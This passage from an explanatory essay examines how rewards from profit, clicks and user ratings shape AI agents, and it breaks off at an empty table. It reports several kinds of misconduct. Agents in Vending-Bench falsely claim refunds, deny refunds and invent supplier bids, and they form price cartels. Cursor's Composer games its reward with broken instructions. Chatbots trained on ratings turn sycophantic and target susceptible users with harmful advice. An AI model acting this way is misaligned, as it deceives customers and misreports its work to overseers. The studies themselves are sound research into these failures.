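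Late harm is the hardest kind for an agent to learn from. With the discount factor of 0.95 a day from the earlier training example, an injury 300 days away counts for about two ten-millionths of its full weight. Raising the factor to 0.998 increases that weight to 0.55, but the agent still has to work out which of several hundred earlier actions was responsible. ACCORD needed more than 10,000 patients and over three years to detect a difference in deaths of about one percentage point. An agent that coaches one person can't learn of such a difference from its own experience. An agent that pools data across users could do so if it kept randomised comparison groups, but it would have to continue the harmful treatment while the deaths accumulated. By the time CAST's organisers stopped the two drugs, 37 more people had died on them than on placebo.

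Even without any injury, a short-term reward can favour the wrong plan. Lee and colleagues suggest that PEARL's effect may have faded because its reward covered only the next 24 hours, so the algorithm was not penalised when a message worked that day but put the user off later. For example, over sixty days, a stern style of message might add 500 steps a day for ten days before the user deletes the app, while a gentle style might add 200 steps a day throughout. The stern style yields 5,000 extra steps and the gentle one 12,000. An agent trained on daily readings would still favour the stern style, because it receives high readings from those users until they delete the app and none afterwards.

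## What happens when the reward is sales, profit or clicks?

A fitness agent works for the person whose steps it counts, but a shop agent works for the shop's owner and earns its reward from customers. If the owner wants only profit, then profit is the target rather than a proxy for it, and the agent can do exactly what the owner wants while leaving customers worse off.

Suppose a snack costs the shop $1 and a customer would pay up to $5 for it. At a price of $2, the shop gains $1 and the customer gains $3. At $4.90, the shop gains $3.90 and the customer gains 10 cents. The customer buys either way, so the sale alone doesn't distinguish the two prices. Rewarding an agent for profit favors the higher price, and the extra $2.90 of profit comes entirely from the customer.

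### What a purchase or a click reveals

Economists often assume that people's choices show what they want, an idea called revealed preference. Someone who pays $2 for a snack presumably expected it to be worth at least $2 to them. But people also choose things they would rather not have chosen. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping the host would take it away. The host's conclusion would probably have been right if the bowl had held salad.

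Their model applies this to someone viewing posts or videos one after another. The user has a thoughtful side and an impulsive side. While the thoughtful side is interested, each item is worth $\bar v$ on average, and viewing it takes time that would be worth $W$ elsewhere. After each item, the thoughtful side stays interested with probability $q$. Once it has had enough, the user would like to leave, but with probability $p$ each item draws the impulsive side on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's moreishness. On average, a visit then gives

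$$\text{benefit} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted and the second covers the items viewed after that. If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away altogether. With $W = 1$, $\bar v = 2$ and $q = 0.8$, raising the moreishness has these effects:

| Moreishness $p$ | Items viewed per visit | Benefit to the user |
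|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

An algorithm that maximises the length of visits settles on a moreishness of 5/6, where visits are twice as long as at the start and the user gets no benefit from them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever moreishness is the only thing the platform varies. A platform could also reach the same nine items per visit by offering content that holds the thoughtful side's interest for longer, and the user's benefit would then be 9 rather than 1.

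Some moreishness can be good for users. If the value of each item also rises with moreishness, as $2 + 0.8p$, the benefit climbs from 5 to 6 as $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls, reaching zero when $p$ is about 0.9, while visits keep getting longer. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall with reward models, but here the signal is real behaviour and contains no prediction error.

The platform in this model aims to make its users happy, so greed doesn't cause the result. But the model's assumption that users can estimate the value of a visit, and stop coming when it is negative, may be too optimistic. Someone who always expects to look for five minutes and stays for an hour could keep coming back even though every visit leaves them worse off.

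### Staying, returning and being glad of it

An early chatbot experiment shows how two measures of behaviour can conflict. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) worked on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. They trained a small reward model on users' past behaviour, had the unchanged chatbot write four replies each time, and sent the one with the highest score. The formula for best-of-$n$ sampling gives a divergence of only about 0.6 nats from the original chatbot's output, so the optimisation was quite gentle.

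For 30 days, separate groups of new users talked to chatbots with different reward models. One reward model predicted whether the conversation would continue, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a different one, and a third whether both would happen. The changes are relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
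|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that produced the longest conversations was the least effective at bringing people back. This is unlikely to be due to chance, since the retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points. In other tests, Irvine and colleagues lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

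Returning is probably the better sign of the two, since people have some time to think before they open the app again. But the experiment didn't measure whether users were glad they had come back. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a return shows only that the user expects a visit to be worth more than nothing, and even that assumes the user's expectations are right.

To find out whether people want what they engage with, researchers have to ask them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). Twitter's algorithm chose tweets largely by predicting engagement, such as replies and retweets. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. The team also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person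 followed, then asked the person about all the tweets in random order.

Users liked the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly more than a chronological selection overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection (by 0.18). The algorithm's political tweets expressed far more anger (0.75 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other side (0.24), and reading them left people feeling worse about their political opponents. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. So engagement was a passable guide to what these users said they wanted in general, but a bad guide to which political tweets they wanted.

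Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets that each user had rated highest. It contained less anger and less partisan material, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common, so asking people what they want also has side effects.

The audit covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also can't show lasting harm. Milli and colleagues cite a separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram that changed people's feeds and found no significant effect on political hostility within three months.

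### Advertising text trained on clicks

A language model can write new posts, instead of only choosing among existing ones as a ranking algorithm does. Meta has trained a language model called AdLlama to write advertisements that people click. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which suggests rewordings of an advertiser's own text. It has 7 billion parameters and starts from Llama 2 Chat, now an old model.

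The training signal came from tests in which advertisers ran several texts with the same picture, title and audience. In each pair of texts, the one with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click) counted as preferred. The team trained a reward model on these pairs, as developers do with raters' choices in RLHF. They then used reinforcement learning to train AdLlama to write text that the reward model scored highly, with the usual KL penalty and a penalty for length. They added the length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long, which may be another case of a proxy favouring length.

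AdLlama's reward is only partly grounded, because it was a prediction of clicks based on one fixed batch of past data, and the prediction was not updated with new clicks during training.

Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 on 34,849 American advertisers. About half, chosen at random, got AdLlama, and the rest got a model trained to imitate well-written ads. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13%, so it's fairly certain that AdLlama increased the rate, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their ads, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that the advertisers liked its suggestions.

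They acknowledge that clicks are usually a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to make a good training signal. Suppose 10,000 people see an ad, 310 click on it, and one in fifty of those who click buys something. The click count has a random error of about 6%, while the purchase count, at only six, has an error of about 40%. A developer who wants precise feedback on each text therefore has a strong reason to use clicks, even though they are further from the goal. The developer of a tutor has the same reason to use practice marks.

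The main results cover clicks, views and the number of ads, but not whether the new text was accurate or whether customers were happy with what they bought. Advertisers had to approve each text before it ran, which gives some protection against false claims. That protection is limited because advertisers also want clicks.

### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over customers, voters and social media users, then checked whether the models made more false claims than before.

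In the sales task, the model read the description of an electronics product on Amazon and wrote competing pitches for it. Another language model, gpt-4o-mini, played 20 customers with different life stories, each of whom wrote down some thoughts and picked a pitch. In the other two tasks, the models wrote campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The instructions told the models to stay truthful.

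El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to produce the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what each customer thought of the pitches. An agent rewarded only with sales would have to learn to predict its audience without that explicit training.

They then compared messages from the trained and original models, again with simulated audiences. A win rate of 50% is a tie. A stronger model, gpt-4o, checked the messages for claims that the source material didn't support. With text feedback, the results were:

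| Task | Model | Win rate against the original | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims increased in five of the six rows. In one sales example, the original model's pitch for a watch case didn't say what the case was made of. After text feedback, the pitch described the case as "soft and flexible silicone", a detail that wasn't in the product description. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also rose by 6 to 13%, depending on the model and method, though whether that counts as misalignment is debatable.

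The paper's summary overstates the sales result. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the gain is a margin in head-to-head contests, not units sold. Under the method that produced the 6.3% gain, false claims rose by only 5.7%. Even the 14% rise is only about three more misleading pitches in 1,024, which is smaller than the variation between the checker's three passes over the *original* model's pitches (1.8% to 2.5% flagged as misleading). Qwen's social media result is much firmer, because the number of posts with false claims rose from about 17 to 49 and the checker's passes barely differed.

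Deception also didn't consistently increase with success. Under rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's false sales claims rose by 57% while its win rate barely changed, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they won more readers. When El and Zou replaced the customers' life stories with basic facts such as age and income, false sales claims rose by an average of 18%, but disinformation in the elections task didn't change on average. The experiment is good evidence that optimising for an audience can make a model less honest even when it is instructed to be honest, but it doesn't establish a consistent relationship between honesty and sales.

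El and Zou also asked people to compare pitches from the original Llama and the one trained with text feedback. The trained model won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% with simulated customers. But these people also saw only the text. Neither they nor the simulated customers received the product, so they couldn't discover that, for example, a watch case was made of the wrong material. The reward was therefore based on what buyers thought of the product before they had it. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrication because they can draw on outside knowledge.

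### Agents told to make money

An agent can also pursue profit because someone tells it to, without any training on profit. The best-known test of this is Vending-Bench, from the AI security company Andon Labs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are adversarial. The main score is the average over five runs.

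Early agents failed mostly through incompetence. In one run of the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not stock its machine, wrote that it had closed the business, and later wrote a complaint about fees charged after the closure.

Futurism reported that by February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was turning a starting balance of $500 into an average of about $8,000. It did so partly by telling a customer it had processed a refund when it hadn't, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. It also got a 40% price cut from a supplier after falsely claiming to be a loyal customer who bought exclusively from them. Claude World quotes the model's end-of-year review, which listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and estimated the savings at hundreds of dollars.

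Deception disappeared and then returned in later Claude models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 made less money, took part in fewer price cartels, and showed none of the deception seen in earlier Claude models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to suppliers, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Claude Opus 5 later set a record average of $11,182 in a version of Vending-Bench where agents compete. It invented rival supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

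However, agents can win without being dishonest. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the competitive version with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) takes this account from Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, but he was citing Andon Labs' results.

Developers had trained these agents on other things, so the agents had not learned to cheat from vending profits. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the instructions told them to do "whatever it takes" to maximise their bank balance. A model could reasonably read that as permission to compete aggressively in a game, and Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation. The benchmark is therefore poor evidence of how often such agents would cheat real customers. But the instructions can't fully explain the models'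 conduct, which varied widely in the same kind of test, so earlier training must matter too.

Opus 4.6 kept money by avoiding refunds in the benchmark, but this didn't change its weights. If an agent were trained on profit, saving hundreds of dollars this way would make it more likely to refuse refunds the next year, whether or not anyone had told it to do whatever it takes. El and Zou's models show the beginnings of this effect, since they became less truthful after training even though they were instructed to be truthful.

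Running a shop well is still hard for many agents. *AutoVend* (October 2026), a benchmark, has agents manage a network of vending machines and pay for every restocking visit. Four of the five language models tested did worse than a simple rule-based program for controlling stock.

With real customers, the first failures came from people taking advantage of the agent. In 2025, Anthropic let a version of Claude called Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions to "generate profits" by stocking popular products. The profit signal was accurate throughout, but employees understood Claudius better than it understood them and talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius for the job.

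Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, such as software for keeping track of customers. The project added shops in New York and London, and Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The Decoder notes that people could still manipulate the agent, that it still made legal errors, and that agents without strict guidelines tend to be too friendly to do good business. Training such an agent on profit would presumably remove this excess friendliness, which would help the shop but might hurt some of its customers.

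### Refunds, rivals and the law

Commercial signals have several advantages as rewards. A purchase costs the buyer money, so it is harder to fake than a click or a thumbs up. Businesses already record purchases and clicks in enormous numbers, and nobody has to pay raters. These records also show what people did, whereas people who answer a survey may describe the person they would like to be. A shop that sells bad products can lose money through refunds, fines and customers who leave.

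Refunds can make honesty more profitable than lying. Suppose an honest pitch sells a product to 50 of every 100 visitors and a false one sells it to 56, roughly the advantage that Llama gained from training. At $10 per sale, the false pitch brings in an extra $60. If each return costs the shop that $10 plus $5 for shipping, four extra returns among the 56 buyers cancel the gain. With more returns than that, an agent rewarded for profit after returns would learn to describe the product accurately, even without a rule about honesty.

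This works only if customers notice the problem and the shop pays. Many buyers would never find out what their watch case is made of. An agent that handles complaints about its own work can also protect its reward by rejecting them, as Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 did in simulation.

Fines have a different weakness as a training signal, because they may be too rare for an agent to learn from. El and Zou point out that a claim like the one about silicone could break American law, since Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. If a dishonest shop has a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 million fine each month, lying costs it $100 a month on average. But the shop has a 99% chance of going ten years without a fine, so an agent that learns only from the shop's accounts would most likely treat lying as free. The owner can read the law and forbid the lie, but that adds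 a human judgement to the reward.

Customers benefit when competing sellers undercut one another, but agents can agree to keep prices up. Vending Times (2026) reports that the agents in the Opus 5 test began coordinating prices once they learned that they would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. The number of broken agreements is a poor measure of harm, because a seller who breaks a price-fixing agreement by charging less helps customers.

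An owner who wants to use refunds to deter bad behavior by the agent could lower its reward for every refund request, whether or not the shop pays it. The agent would then have no reason to ignore requests, but it could still protect its reward by making them harder to file.

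## What happens when the reward is a user's rating?

A user can rate an agent's help before or after finding out how well it worked. In Silver and Sutton's terms, a user who eats a cake made from the agent's recipe and says it was dry gives a grounded reward. A thumbs up on the recipe before baking is a prejudgement, even though it comes from the user rather than a paid expert.

Whether a quick rating is grounded depends on what the user wanted. Someone who asked for a joke has already felt its full effect when they rate it, but someone who asked whether to stop taking a medicine won't know for weeks whether the answer was good. The second person's rating reflects how the answer made them feel and how sound it seemed. Those are real effects of the answer, but not the ones they wanted help with. Chat products use the same button for both ratings, and a reward model trained on the clicks has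 no direct way to tell the two kinds apart.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On Friday 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This is sycophancy, telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. By that Sunday OpenAI was changing the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

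OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the company's April update. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

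A small change in the reward weights can change which answer training favours. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary reward and 2 points lower on thumbs ratings. If thumbs ratings make up 30% of the total and the primary reward makes up the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall by 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. At 40%, it scores lower by 0.2. Training therefore favours the flattering answer once the weight on thumbs ratings passes one third.

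OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. So the episode is good evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't show that this data alone would have caused the problem.

OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. It had no launch test for sycophancy, and its other automated tests looked good. A small number of users had also tried the update and seemed to like it, but that trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval, so the trial had little chance of exposing the fault. OpenAI later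 said it was wrong to go with the users over the testers. It now says that it will block a launch over concerns about behaviour even if users' ratings look good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta has published the kind of measurements that OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama partly to earn heart emojis from users of the Meta AI chatbot. Users gave a heart to only about one message in a thousand, so the team trained a reward model to predict which messages would get one, using a million past exchanges, a tenth of them with hearts.

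The researchers combined this prediction with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

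The helpfulness figures are scores from a reward model trained on experts' preferences, so it is hard to tell what a user would notice from a 16% drop. The goodbyes are easier to interpret. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The most heavily trained version began ending conversations that users had not finished, and when a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

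The 28% rise amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Those same replies contained about 2,080 more goodbyes. The margin of error is wider than the stated range of about 19% to 37%, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

The reward model worked as intended, since real users gave more hearts to the versions it favoured. The failure arose because getting hearts is different from being useful, and even a perfect prediction of hearts would not have fixed that. Meta's team chose hearts because they correlated with loyalty. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. But this compares different users, and warm people who enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more, whichever model answers them. It therefore doesn't follow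 that a model that gets more hearts will keep more users.

Rewarding hearts also conflicts with safety, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one. The reward model learned to give refusals lower scores, and filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. For future work, they suggest optimising hearts only among replies that already score well on helpfulness, which should rule out most unrequested goodbyes.

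Javed wants an agent that would learn from one user alone, but these reactions are too rare for that. Someone who exchanges 50 messages a day with such an agent would give it about 18 hearts a year.

### Code that users accept or keep

Programmers rate an assistant's code without pressing any special button, because they either use the code or don't. Cursor trains on this signal. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that guesses a programmer's next edit and may display it as a suggestion. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

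$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

A suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only when $p$ is above 25%. After training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives about 1.01, so users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. That looks like a real benefit, and it depends on a reward that doesn't penalize the model for making no suggestion.

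Users who accept a suggestion are still judging it by reading it, and a bug may appear only when the program runs. Cursor gets a later signal for its coding agent, Composer, by checking whether an edit stays in the user's code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning users' responses into rewards and say they can release a retrained model every five hours. In one comparison, edits persisted 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and the post gives no margins of error.

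Composer also found two ways to avoid bad scores. One was to issue broken instructions on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer has to use a fixed format for instructions to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid instruction. If a success scores 1 and a failure −1, an honest attempt at a task with a 30% chance of success scores −0.4 on average, while a discarded example counts as 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken instructions as failures. A fitness agent can benefit in the same way if its reward skips days when the user leaves the wristband off.

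Composer's other exploit was to ask a clarifying question instead of writing risky code. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. This exploit was harder to fix because programmers do want questions when a request is ambiguous. The rate of edits fell steeply until the team noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and his co-authors think real users make reward hacking riskier but also harder to get away with, because people who are trying to get work done will complain. Each attempted hack then "essentially becomes a bug report". This is persuasive for faults that users or engineers can see, such as a collapse in the number of edits, which is obvious on a chart. It is less persuasive for a security hole that nobody discovers for a year, because until then the edit stays in the code and looks like a success.

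### Targeting the few who can be misled

These deployments changed several things at once or reported only the measures the company chose. In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran controlled experiments for *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used simulated users because testing harmful advice on real ones would be unethical. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now old model, and other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the team trained the chatbot towards replies with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones.

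| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage it |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see this | No mention of the error | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| A user is unsure about trying something harmful | Advice that led the user to try it and enjoy it | To leave out the dangers |
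| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original chatbot behaved well in nearly all these conversations, apart from some in the third row, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward this behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real people would. It shows that when users reward harmful behaviour, a simple training method can quickly produce it, despite earlier safety training.

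Most people would not rate a chatbot highly for encouraging an addiction, so the team also ran the drug-abuse conversations with a mixed population in which as few as 2% of users were susceptible. The conversations included hints about those users' character. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use in the susceptible users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the hints didn't indicate that the susceptible users were gullible.

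A hypothetical example shows why such a small minority matters. Suppose honest advice pleases 80% of ordinary users and 20% of susceptible users, while encouragement pleases 10% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible users.

- If the chatbot is honest with everyone, 78.8% of its ratings are good.
- If it encourages everyone, only 11.6% are good.
- If it encourages the susceptible 2% and is honest with the rest, 80.2% are good.

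A developer who watched the average rise from 78.8% to 80.2% would see an ordinary small improvement. Paid raters create less of this risk because a model usually has no information about the rater who will score it, so it can learn only what works on raters in general.

The team tried two defences. First, they mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to three quarters of the data. This barely reduced the harm in the drug-abuse conversations, but it improved the chatbot's scores on public safety tests, which would make a developer more confident in a model that was hardly any safer. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. That helped in some situations, but when bookings failed, the chatbot stopped lying about success and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New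 York in such weather.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. Even the worst chatbots often scored about the same as before training, and those that targeted only 2% of users showed no difference. When a trained chatbot wrote private reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues expected longer horizons to make things worse, but training over conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to show whether they do. A few months later, OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, which showed that optimising real users' ratings could also contribute to harm, though nobody has shown that the model picked out vulnerable people.

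### More convincing without being more correct

Another experiment from 2024 used real people as judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and in the other it wrote a program. The team then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and paid them more for judging correctly.

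Training raised people's approval rate for the models' work by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how accurate the work was. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For wrong programs, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models invented more believable evidence, and they wrote tangled programs that passed the simple checks people tended to run.

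Later work has put the cause of this result in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the original study's code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model hadn't seen the stories at all, so it couldn't check the answers against them. A model trained this way has little to learn except how to sound right.

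They then repeated one of the three set-ups with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the part with human judges or rerun the programming task, where the training had cut about a third of the prompts short. So the original study shows that people can become worse at judging a model's work after the model is trained, but is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Carroll also co-led the 2024 experiments with simulated users. He and his co-authors still accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

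Wen's team defended the limited information as a deliberate part of the design, because human judges often lack the full facts. That defence has some force for users' ratings, whatever its merits for paid raters. People ask an assistant about a medicine or a contract largely because they don't know the answer, so they are in much the same position as a judge who hasn't read the story. The comparison is weaker for the model, since a current model often has the facts and can earn approval by being right.

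### How people rate advice that flatters them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how flattering advice affects the people who receive it. They first collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but eleven leading AI models of the time sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

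The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot endorsed what half of them had done and disapproved of what the others had done. Those it endorsed rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

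The two other experiments used invented conflicts and found larger effects on people's judgement. Participants trusted the advice less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. A cold, machine-like style didn't reduce its influence either. Many participants described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair".

These experiments compare endorsement with disapproval and include no neutral adviser, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. It is therefore unclear how much the endorsing chatbot influenced people compared with no advice. In the live chats, it is also unclear who had been right, and some participants may have been correct to feel vindicated. According to the study's 2025 preprint, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts. The finding about ratings doesn't depend on who was right, because people preferred the endorsing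 chatbot in all three experiments, including the two where a crowd had judged the behaviour wrong. A developer who trained a chatbot on those ratings would be rewarding it for endorsing users.

All these ratings came straight after the advice, before anyone had tried it on the other person. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers some evidence from real usage of what happens later. It examines thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude that could weaken a user's grasp of facts or control over their own values or actions. Users gave these risky conversations a thumbs up more often than average. But where users had already acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgements, the share of thumbs up was well below average, and many expressed regret.

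This pattern fits the idea that people judge advice better after experiencing its consequences. But the method partly produces this pattern, because regret was one of the signs that a conversation had affected someone. The remaining group, users who had come to hold distorted beliefs about reality, is more worrying. They still gave more thumbs up than average, presumably because they had not found out that they were wrong.

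### Waiting until the user knows the outcome

If early ratings reward promises, a natural remedy is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with chatbots that advise shoppers. They distinguish the value that a user expects just after the conversation from the value that follows from what actually happens:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)].$$

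Here $U(s)$ measures how good situation $s$ is for the user. In the first formula, the probabilities $b$ are the user's beliefs after talking to the chatbot, so the chatbot can raise the value by changing those beliefs. In the second, the probabilities $P$ come from a model of the world that doesn't take the conversation as input.

Suppose a shopper who needs an 8K television asks a chatbot about one that isn't 8K. Buying a suitable set is worth 1 to the shopper, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot falsely says the set is 8K and the shopper is 90% sure that's true, the shopper expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the chatbot tells the truth, the shopper buys nothing and gets 0. An immediate rating would therefore be higher if the chatbot lies, because the shopper discovers that the purchase is worth −1 only after opening the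 box.

Training can't easily wait for deliveries, so the team had a language model simulate what happened after each conversation, then collected ratings based on the simulated outcome. The simulation needn't be very accurate, as long as the chatbot's claims can't influence its mistakes. If it wrongly shows an 8K screen one time in five, the lie still scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is worse than honesty. In Silver and Sutton's terms, the rating is still a prejudgement because nobody has measured a real consequence, but the chatbot can't improve it by raising the shopper's hopes.

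In simulated shops, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction, but the real value of the advice fell below zero. Training with simulated hindsight raised both. In a later experiment, 200 people each shopped with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
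|---|---|---|
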